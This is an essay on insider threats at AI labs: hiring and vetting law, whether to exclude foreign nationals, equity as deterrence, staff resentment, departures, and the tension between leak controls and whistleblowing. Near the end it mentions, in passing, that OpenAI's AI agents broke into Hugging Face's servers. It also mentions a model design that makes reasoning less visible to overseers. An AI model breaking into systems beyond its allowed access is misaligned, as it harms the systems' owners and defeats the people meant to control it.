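American discrimination law treats national origin and citizenship differently. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject someone because of their national origin, so a lab can't refuse to hire an American because his parents came from China. The act makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance or similar approval under a federal security programme. A lab probably couldn't rely on this exception if it acted on a voluntary recommendation from an intelligence agency.

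Immigration law also forbids most employers to prefer citizens over recent permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas lack this protection. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which had argued that export rules kept it from hiring refugees. The department pointed out that those rules treat refugees much like citizens. It dropped the case in 2025 under the new administration, but the law didn't change.

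California, where most leading labs have their headquarters, restricts how employers can investigate people. If a lab pays an outside firm to look into someone's character and way of life, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the lab to tell that person what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He has a point. If the report reveals that investigators linked an applicant to a front company in Beijing, a real agent learns that the front has been discovered and can warn others who use it.

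The protections exist because investigators make mistakes and the person concerned is often the only one who can spot them. Many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so an investigator who searches Chinese company records for "Wei Zhang" could easily mistake someone at a missile manufacturer for the person being vetted. That person could correct the error in a few minutes if he saw the report.

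Even the FBI makes such mistakes. In 2015 it arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending China the design of an American device called a pocket heater. Other physicists explained that the drawings showed something else. Prosecutors dropped the case within four months. If the accusation had stayed in a confidential file, Xi might simply have stopped getting jobs.

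The conflict is also narrower than Lyons suggests. California's main disclosure duties apply to reports bought from outside firms, so a lab with its own investigators avoids many of them, though it must usually share any public records it collects. Employers also don't need an employee's permission for a check when they suspect that employee of misconduct. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override California's procedures for a few sensitive AI jobs.

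If an agency makes a recommendation without giving reasons, applicants could be worse off than people who apply for an official clearance. The US government gives people it refuses a clearance as full an explanation as national security permits, and a chance to appeal. An AI researcher who loses a job because of an agency's recommendation should have at least the same rights.

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its London headquarters, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. Refusing all Chinese citizens would therefore normally be unlawful, although the act allows proportionate measures to protect national security.

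Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires employers to show that vetting is necessary and proportionate, and to tell people what data they collect. An applicant's consent is rarely enough, because someone who wants a job can't freely refuse. Employers need extra justification to use information that reveals ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and a review of foreign ties can easily reveal all three. People can normally ask for a copy of their data, but British law lets an employer withhold material if releasing it would harm national security or the prevention of crime. EU countries add their own employment rules, so a lab may not be able to use the same questionnaire in Paris and Dublin.

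### Should labs exclude some nationals?

In June 2026, senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the US Energy Department to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the government's national laboratories, citing more than 5,000 visits in a year, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026). They have also introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access by people from adversary countries. They point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The same argument could apply to private AI labs, whose technology may be just as valuable.

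The best argument for vetting foreign staff differently is that a loyal person can still be vulnerable to coercion. China has used relatives to put pressure on people in America. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The people behind it had flown his elderly father over from China to deliver a threat. The same method would work on an AI researcher.

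Nationality is a poor guide to this danger, though. A US citizen with parents in Chengdu is much more exposed to it than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Excluding staff who have family in China could also make coercion harder to detect, because an engineer who expects to lose his job for having a mother there is unlikely to report that officials have visited her.

Excluding citizens of a rival state would also remove mostly loyal staff, even if they were much more likely than others to turn against the lab. Suppose 500 of a lab's 5,000 employees are citizens of such a state, and each has a 0.5% yearly chance of turning against the lab, ten times the chance for everyone else. The lab can expect 2.5 malicious insiders a year from this group and 2.25 from the other 4,500. Dismissing all 500 would roughly halve the expected number of malicious insiders, but on average more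 than 497 of those dismissed would have stayed loyal that year. If the two groups are equally risky, dismissing a tenth of the staff would remove only about a tenth of the malicious insiders.

The lab could reduce the risk to its weights by the same proportion while affecting far fewer people. If five of the 50 people who can read the weights belong to the riskier group, moving those five to other work also roughly halves the risk from those 50. This is still unfair to people who have done nothing wrong, but five people lose some access instead of 500 losing their jobs. In either case, the rival state can approach someone else. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were all American citizens.

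Dismissed researchers would also take what they know to another employer, and the main alternative is China, which recruits foreign-trained scientists through schemes such as the Qiming programme. Even so, when the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, it found in 2025 that 87 still did. Forcing such people out would give a rival their skills and the knowledge of a lab's methods they had gained over years.

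### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. It produced some serious convictions, including that of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation through its employees. But prosecutors also pursued academics who had failed to declare Chinese funding or positions, often without alleging that they had passed on any secrets.

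Anming Hu, who studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest in 2020. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge then acquitted him. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.

MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted about a quarter. The rest were not necessarily innocent, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had helped create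 a harmful perception of bias.

It seems to have frightened many people whom nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic also affected who stayed. Still, an AI lab that treats Chinese staff as suspects should expect some of its best people to look for jobs elsewhere.

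### Should the government do the vetting?

Unlike a lab, a government can search intelligence files and prosecute applicants who lie to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that labs would eventually need government-grade vetting and security clearances to withstand China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require clearances or an equivalent check at the top level of their scale.

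A lab normally needs a government contract that involves classified work before it can apply for clearances. The US government also gives full clearances only to US citizens. Requiring clearances for core researchers would exclude British and Canadian staff as well as Chinese staff, and many labs would lose much of their team.

Clearances are also slow. In 2024 the fastest 90% of top-secret cases took around eight months on average. During that wait, the project's methods could change, or the researcher could take an offer from a lab that didn't require a clearance.

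Adding thousands of AI staff could lengthen the queue for state vetting. Officials already struggle to check the academics whom the Pentagon funds. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the department turned to AI after a watchdog criticised it for understaffing, and that experts feared the software could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage.

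State vetting would also give officials a say in whom a private company employs. In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that the company's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns. That concern may have been sincere, but an administration that controlled clearances could delay them for a lab it was in dispute with, or refuse them to researchers who had criticised it. If everyone who could see a lab's most powerful models depended on the government for access, they might also be less willing to report officials who misused those models.

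Labs have their own reasons to resist state vetting. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says some of them may not want the oversight that defence companies accept, according to Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026). Labs have instead begun to hire people from government. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic from the intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These recruits bring experience, but they lose their access to secret files when they leave government.

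The June memorandum would allow a compromise in which the lab does the vetting and asks an agency to check a few names. If the agency checked only the 50 people who can read the weights, this would take little of its time, and it would search intelligence records, the one check a lab can't do itself. The arrangement would work best if the agency had a deadline and gave reasons when it objected, and if the lab made the final decision. It would do little about insiders with no intelligence record, such as Ding and probably most others.

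### China's limits on its own researchers

China worries instead that its own AI experts will leave or talk. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the experts might reveal secrets, or that America might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The reports that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports came soon after.

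Chinese labs employ few foreigners, yet their government considers leaks enough of a risk to restrict its own citizens' travel. The American proposals to exclude Chinese nationals, by contrast, are based on the assumption that the risk comes from foreign nationals. Travel restrictions make it harder for a foreign lab to hire researchers or for a stranger to question them at a conference. But they don't stop anyone from sending a message or moving to a domestic competitor, and they give talented researchers who want to travel a good reason to leave before becoming important enough to lose their passports.

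## Can pay, ownership and shared purpose keep staff loyal?

An employee with valuable stock and a good career at a lab has a lot to lose by betraying it. The protection this gives the lab depends on how likely the employee thinks they are to get caught. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler used this reasoning to argue for paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if they were fired for taking a bribe.

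### The price of a betrayal

Suppose an outsider offers an employee a sum B for a copy of the weights. If the employee simply compares expected gains with expected losses, they accept when

B > q(S + P) + M

Here q is the chance that the lab catches them, S is the wealth and career they would then lose, and P is the legal penalty in money terms. M is the moral cost, the extra money it would take to overcome their reluctance even if they were certain to get away with it.

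If P and M are zero, an employee with $10 million at stake and a 30% chance of getting caught has an expected loss of $3 million, so any larger offer succeeds. If the chance is 5%, an offer just above $500,000 is enough.

| Chance of getting caught | $1 million at stake | $10 million at stake | $44 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2.2 million |
| 30% | $300,000 | $3 million | $13.2 million |
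| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million | $39.6 million |

Pay therefore deters people only to the extent that detection works. Raising q from 5% to 30% deters them as much as multiplying everyone's financial stake by six. If 50 people can read the weights and each has $10 million at stake, matching that improvement through pay alone would mean giving each of them another $50 million, or $2.5 billion in total. The lab could hire a very good security team for a small fraction of that.

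A state can also outbid the lab. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for one operation by an SL4 attacker and up to $1 billion at SL5. An employee with a 5% chance of being detected would need $200 million at stake to turn down $10 million. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security, argued that commercial incentives might get some companies to SL3 or SL4 but would not get them to SL5. He guessed that SL5 could take a third of a company's budget.

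Intelligence services have often paid very little, though. By the formula, the $70,000 that Glenn Duffie Shriver received from Chinese officers would not be enough to recruit anyone with $10 million at stake, even at a 5% chance of detection. So high pay probably protects a lab from low offers.

The value of q that matters is the employee's own estimate of the chance of getting caught. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. A lab that is good at detecting copying loses much of the benefit if it never tells its staff. If an employee explains a training method to a friend over dinner, q is close to zero, so S and P have little effect and the lab is relying almost entirely on M.

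### How labs use stock to hold people

Most of the wealth at stake is equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Staff usually earn it in instalments over about four years, a process called vesting, and anyone who leaves early gives up any equity that hasn't vested. A retention bonus similarly pays people who are still employed on a given date. A clawback clause lets the employer take back pay, usually after misconduct.

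Unvested shares are the most dependable part of S, because the lab can cancel them the day it catches an employee stealing. It needs a clawback clause to take back vested shares. Once an employee has sold the shares, the lab generally has to sue for the money.

In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 research and engineering staff special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, paid over two years. Later that year, according to the Wall Street Journal, the company dropped a rule that new hires had to stay six months before any stock vested. The change helps with recruiting, but a new hire can now leave in the third month and keep some stock.

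OpenAI has also let staff sell shares while the company is still private. The Chinese technology news site 36氪 reports in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) that about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more from current and former staff, according to 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June.

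These sales are partly meant to stop staff from leaving for rivals. An employee who can't sell for years may prefer Meta, whose shares anyone can sell once they vest. But the sales also reduce employees' stake in the company, which gives them less reason to stay. Only staff who had held their shares for two years could join the 2025 sale, so some researchers saw colleagues become rich because they had joined earlier. 36氪 suggests that this left later hires feeling badly treated, especially because the company's high valuation left their own shares less room to grow.

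Meta has tried to recruit people with very large pay offers. In 2025 it offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and exceptional share performance. He refused, then joined a few months later on undisclosed terms. By September 2026 he was leaving Meta, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that he had put off his departure until the company launched its new models and assistant, Muse. If so, he stayed longer at least partly to see a project finished.

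### What changes when staff can sell

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so at least 2,500 hold $10 million or less, well below the average.

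After a listing, staff often have to wait before they can sell their shares. *Shares eligible for future sale*, a prospectus template from the law firm Cooley, describes a federal rule that makes holders of one kind of staff share wait 90 days, in addition to any lock-up agreement with the banks. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, with another 35% to follow after its results for 2026. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff, former staff and directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The rest become available in stages over the following year.

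An employee with $10 million of vested stock who sells as soon as the rules allow would still have $5.5 million in shares after the second release. If the lab has a clawback clause but can't recover the cash from those sales, the offer needed to turn this employee falls from $3 million to $1.65 million at a 30% chance of detection, and from $500,000 to $275,000 at 5%.

This overstates the danger, because cash also makes a bribe less tempting. Someone with $4.5 million in the bank has little use for another $300,000 and no debts for a recruiter to exploit. Courts can also take their savings, and they could enjoy little of the money in prison. A listing probably matters more because it frees people to leave and take what they know with them.

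It also creates new differences among staff. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, so even after the shares slipped to $88.30 on the second day, the average option was worth more than $85. A recruit granted stock at the first day's closing price of $97.17 would have been down 9% by then. That recruit's S depends heavily on the market and could shrink just when the company is in trouble and rivals are trying to recruit its staff.

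At a public company, an insider who knows about a serious hidden flaw in a model could also make money by betting against the shares and then leaking the flaw, without having to find a buyer for the information. That would be illegal, and the trade would leave a record. Private companies hardly have this problem.

### Conviction, threats and grudges

The formula can describe people who don't want money, but only with a negative M. This fits a true believer in another country or cause, who feels a duty to help the adversary. Suppose M is minus $1 million for an employee with $10 million at stake. At a 5% chance of detection the threshold is minus $500,000, so this person would betray the lab for nothing, and even pay to do it. At 30% the threshold is $2 million, so the risk of detection can still deter a believer, unless they believe strongly enough to accept ruin. A larger salary at Los Alamos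 would hardly have changed the minds of Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

Coercion works differently, because the target loses something by refusing. If a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's parents, no stock grant makes up for the harm to them. The lab can offer a safe way to report the threat, help for the family, and a promise that the engineer won't lose their job over it.

Personal information makes it easier to blackmail staff, and vetting collects a lot of it. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including clearance forms that listed people's debts and relationships. A lab that makes staff fill in its own version of that form has to guard the answers about as well as it guards its model weights, because a blackmailer could use stolen answers to choose whom to approach.

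Resentment is the only one of these motives that the lab can cause by itself. An employee who feels cheated may think the lab deserves to be harmed, so M falls even if S stays high.

### What makes employees turn against an employer?

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied theft at three plants owned by a manufacturer that had lost contracts. The company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants and left it unchanged at the third. At one of the plants with a pay cut, managers held a long meeting, explained the reasons and expressed regret. At the other, they made a short announcement. Theft more than doubled at the plant with the short announcement and rose much less at the one with the full explanation, then fell back when normal pay returned. The same pay cut thus led to different amounts of theft, depending on how managers treated workers. But the study covered only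 three plants, and the workers stole tools and supplies, not trade secrets.

In a later study of less visible harm, Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas examined tyres made at a Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, during a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s. These tyres failed significantly more often than tyres made at the same plant in calmer years or at other plants at the same time, and Krueger and Mas estimated that the extra failures caused more than 40 deaths. They could not show whether workers damaged tyres deliberately or just took less care, and some of the workers were inexperienced replacements. An AI lab would have the same difficulty determining intent if an aggrieved team let bad training data through.

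The evidence closest to the threat at a lab is a 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme of 49 insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. In 92%, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much a dismissal raises the risk. It does suggest that labs could look for sabotage after such events, and particularly after someone leaves, as more than half of the saboteurs had already left the organisation.

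Layoffs also affect the people who stay. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg compared several hundred American companies and found that cutting 1% of the workforce was associated with a 31% rise in resignations. The rise was smaller at firms with fair procedures for handling complaints. The study didn't measure crimes, but a lab whose main secrets are in people's heads also loses secrets when many of them resign.

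Surveys show weaker but broader links. In a 2005 review of earlier studies, Reeshad Dalal found a correlation of about −0.37 between job satisfaction and harmful behaviour at work, and a nearly identical one for commitment to the organisation. Job satisfaction therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in this behaviour between people. Most of the behaviour was minor, such as lateness or petty theft, and employees often reported it themselves.

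In 2016 Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT asked about two dozen organisations how they treated staff and how often insiders misused their systems. Organisations that supported their employees better tended to report less misuse. The sample is too small to give a useful estimate of the effect, and managers may become less supportive after catching a thief. But treating staff decently costs little compared with a $50 million stock grant, and labs have other reasons to do it.

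This research applies to the bidding for star researchers. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because it would be unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague. A lab that refuses to match an offer may lose the researcher, but matching it may embitter 20 colleagues who have the same access.

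### Hiring people who believe in the work

Amodei also worries that people are joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and the company has begun asking candidates a blunt question about money, Mills (2026) reported in August in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they said no. After five such calls, he said, "the other company gets really sick of it", according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*.

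If these practices work, they raise M, the one term in the formula that doesn't depend on detection. That would especially help protect ideas, which an employee can give away with almost no risk. But any candidate can claim not to care about money. Turning down a much larger salary elsewhere is better evidence, because it costs the candidate money. This test wouldn't expose a planted agent, since a state could easily make up the difference.

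A shared purpose may help to retain staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, which gave its staff a good financial reason to stay, and nobody knows how much of the gap is due to its mission. Staying also doesn't show that someone is loyal, since Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off during his 25 years at the FBI.

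An employer's support for a good cause can even make workers behave worse. In a field experiment, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired workers online for a short job and told some of them that the employer would give to charity. About a fifth more of those workers cheated, perhaps because the donation made them feel they had already done some good. A brief online task differs greatly from a career in AI safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that a noble mission makes employees honest.

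The larger problem is that a committed employee is loyal to the lab's purpose, and may decide that the lab has abandoned it. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argues that Anthropic has already done so. The critic says its leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An employee who joined because of that impression, and now agrees with the critic, might feel that leaking the company's plans was right.

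People hired for a shared belief may also lose it together. If 200 researchers joined a lab to make AI safe, one decision by its leaders could lower M for all of them in the same week. Staff who came for the money would barely react, so a lab may be safer with a mix of motives than with staff who all joined for the same cause.

So far, staff who lose faith in an AI lab's mission seem mostly to have resigned. 凤凰网 reported that an Anthropic researcher left in September 2026 over fears that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control. There is no publicly known case of someone sabotaging a lab's model in protest. A lab can reduce that risk by admitting when its plans change and debating its critics openly, so that staff don't have to choose between staying silent and leaking.

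### When people leave

Most of the knowledge that leaves a lab leaves legally. Luke Metz, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI and then moved to Meta in August 2026. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, calls him the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival labs. Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder, left OpenAI for Google at about the same time. Both could bring knowledge to their new employers without taking any files, and a lab can't make departing staff return what they remember.

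In many American states, an employer can use a non-compete clause to bar a leaver from working for a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 it has treated them as void even if the employee signed them in another state. Some scholars credit this freedom for much of Silicon Valley's success, because it lets good ideas spread quickly among companies. It also makes it harder for a lab to keep a dangerous method secret, because employees who know the method can legally leave to work for a rival.

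Non-competes would only partly help labs keep staff. Matt Marx and colleagues found that after Michigan legalised them in 1985, apparently by accident, the rate at which inventors there changed jobs fell by about 8% relative to similar states. Labs outside California can use a stronger version. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was keeping some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them.

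Paying leavers to sit out a year works by letting their knowledge go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a researcher who waits a year arrives with methods that need nearly three times as much computing power as the best current ones. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's staff at over $100,000 per person per month, so paying 100 leavers in full for a year would cost more than $120 million. The wait may also cause the resentment that the lab is trying to avoid.

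Theft by departing staff is a separate problem, and the formula helps explain why so much theft happens around a resignation. Someone who has signed a competitor's offer has already given up their unvested stock and their future at the lab. They might still lose the new job if they're caught, but S is otherwise much smaller than it was a month earlier.

Cutting off access on the day of resignation is sensible, but staff soon learn to expect this, and a thief will copy files before giving notice. The lab therefore has to search several months of earlier logs. A courteous exit interview also helps, because people who leave knowing exactly what is secret, and without anger, have less excuse and less reason to pass it on.

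After that, the lab can go to court. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, earned about $120 million in bonuses there. In December 2015 he downloaded some 14,000 files, according to a lawsuit by Google's sister company Waymo, and the next month he left to start his own firm, which Uber soon bought. Uber settled with Waymo in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

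The Levandowski case suggests that a famous employer can make theft expensive, at least for the company that hires the thief. It also shows that paying an employee $120 million doesn't keep them loyal once they can leave with the money. Suits against a rival are harder to win when the evidence points only to the individual. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI over departing staff because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself did anything wrong, though she allowed xAI to amend its claims. A lawsuit also does little against someone who has moved to a country that won't enforce the judgment, or who took only what they remembered.

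### Loyal to the company or to the public?

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's legal duty was to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity, not to its investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back, and he returned within five days. Many admired him, and some probably signed because their colleagues had. But the dismissal also endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The employees' strong loyalty to their colleagues and to the company's value set them against the board, which was supposed to represent the public.

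Anthropic's structure could produce a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees that carries votes on limited matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz notes that employees and the founders can together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, some of the people with a say in whether the trust kept its power would have tens of millions of dollars at stake.

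Pledging equity to charity doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, and an employee might make a similar pledge. Someone who plans to fund malaria research with their shares still wants the share price to be high, and may find it easier to justify a risky decision because the proceeds will do good.

Stock therefore gives staff a reason to protect the company's value. Usually this protects the public as well, because a thief who sells the weights to a criminal group harms both the company and the public. But when the company itself is doing something dangerous, stock can discourage staff from reporting it. An engineer who tells a regulator about a hidden safety failure risks the same $10 million as one who sells a training method, and gets no bribe in return. To deter theft and sabotage without deterring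 such reports, a lab has to write its contracts so that staff forfeit stock for proven theft or sabotage, but never for a lawful report.

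## When do measures against insiders silence staff with safety concerns?

A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it, often has to move confidential information, as a spy does. Suppose an engineer copies internal test results to her own laptop. She may plan to sell them to a competitor, or to show a regulator that the lab released a model it knew to be dangerous. The lab's monitoring software would raise the same alert in both cases, because it records what she copied but not why.

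The lab's other measures also affect both thieves and honest employees who report dangers. Confidentiality agreements bind both, an employer in California can usually dismiss either without giving a reason, and restricting each team's access to information leaves fewer people who know enough to report anything. The honest employee may even be easier to deter. A thief can hope to escape notice, but an engineer who reports a danger under her own name can't, so if she expects the lab to punish her, she will see losing her stock as certain.

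### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Departing staff usually lose only their unvested shares, but this threat applied to shares they had already earned.

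Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, by doing so. The agreement is hard to justify as a security measure, because ordinary confidentiality terms already protected OpenAI's secrets. The extra promise barred people who signed from criticising the company, even if they relied entirely on public information.

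After Piper published her findings, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would release former staff from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

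Hilton, Kokotajlo and others then published an open letter with four requests to AI companies, which VentureBeat lists in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent organisations, and to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth and most contentious request was that companies not punish people who shared confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. This leaves open who decides that those methods have failed.

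In July 2024 the press reported that anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI staff needed the company's permission before giving information to regulators. Five senators then asked OpenAI for information about its safety work, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. OpenAI now tells staff that they can go to the authorities without notifying the company.

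### Leopold Aschenbrenner's two documents

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner, who later called for government-grade vetting at AI labs, has described his case in detail.

By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights or main methods. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. When it dismissed him, he says, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

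The official reason was that he had shared a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI, with three outside researchers six months earlier. He says he removed the confidential parts first. When he asked what confidential material remained, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–28, according to Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

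Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the documents and the company's records. But the two disclosures differ, because sending a draft to outsiders can reveal a secret, while a company's board is entitled to know about weak security. If OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner for the memo, it discouraged staff from reporting the weaknesses that a spy would use.

### The dismissals of October 2026

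In September 2026 a news article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source. Its security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

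CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of the article. They say that it damaged their own work, which was to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. They also describe three quite different situations:

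- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. He says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for that investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that his managers, board members and senior executives knew about the work.
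- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end this access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

If Wang's account is accurate, old permissions had not been removed, and she confessed promptly, as a security team should want staff to do. Staff who think she lost her job over it will be slower to admit their own mistakes. But OpenAI hasn't publicly given its version of what she did.

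The Signal chats can't show whether anyone shared a secret either. OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A leaker might do this to destroy evidence, but a careful researcher might also do it to limit what a stolen phone would reveal.

OpenAI can cite its misconduct policy, published in January 2026, which lists unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties among its examples of misconduct. The researchers can fairly reply that these examples don't explain what someone who works with outside organisations may tell those organisations, or how. They asked OpenAI to write clear rules for such contacts "so that no one has to guess".

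The company was also dealing with a suspected spy that week. It found the recorder in its conference room on 30 September, the day before it dismissed the researchers. It had questioned them before it found the recorder, so the discovery probably didn't prompt the investigation. But it may have made the security team less inclined to give anyone the benefit of the doubt.

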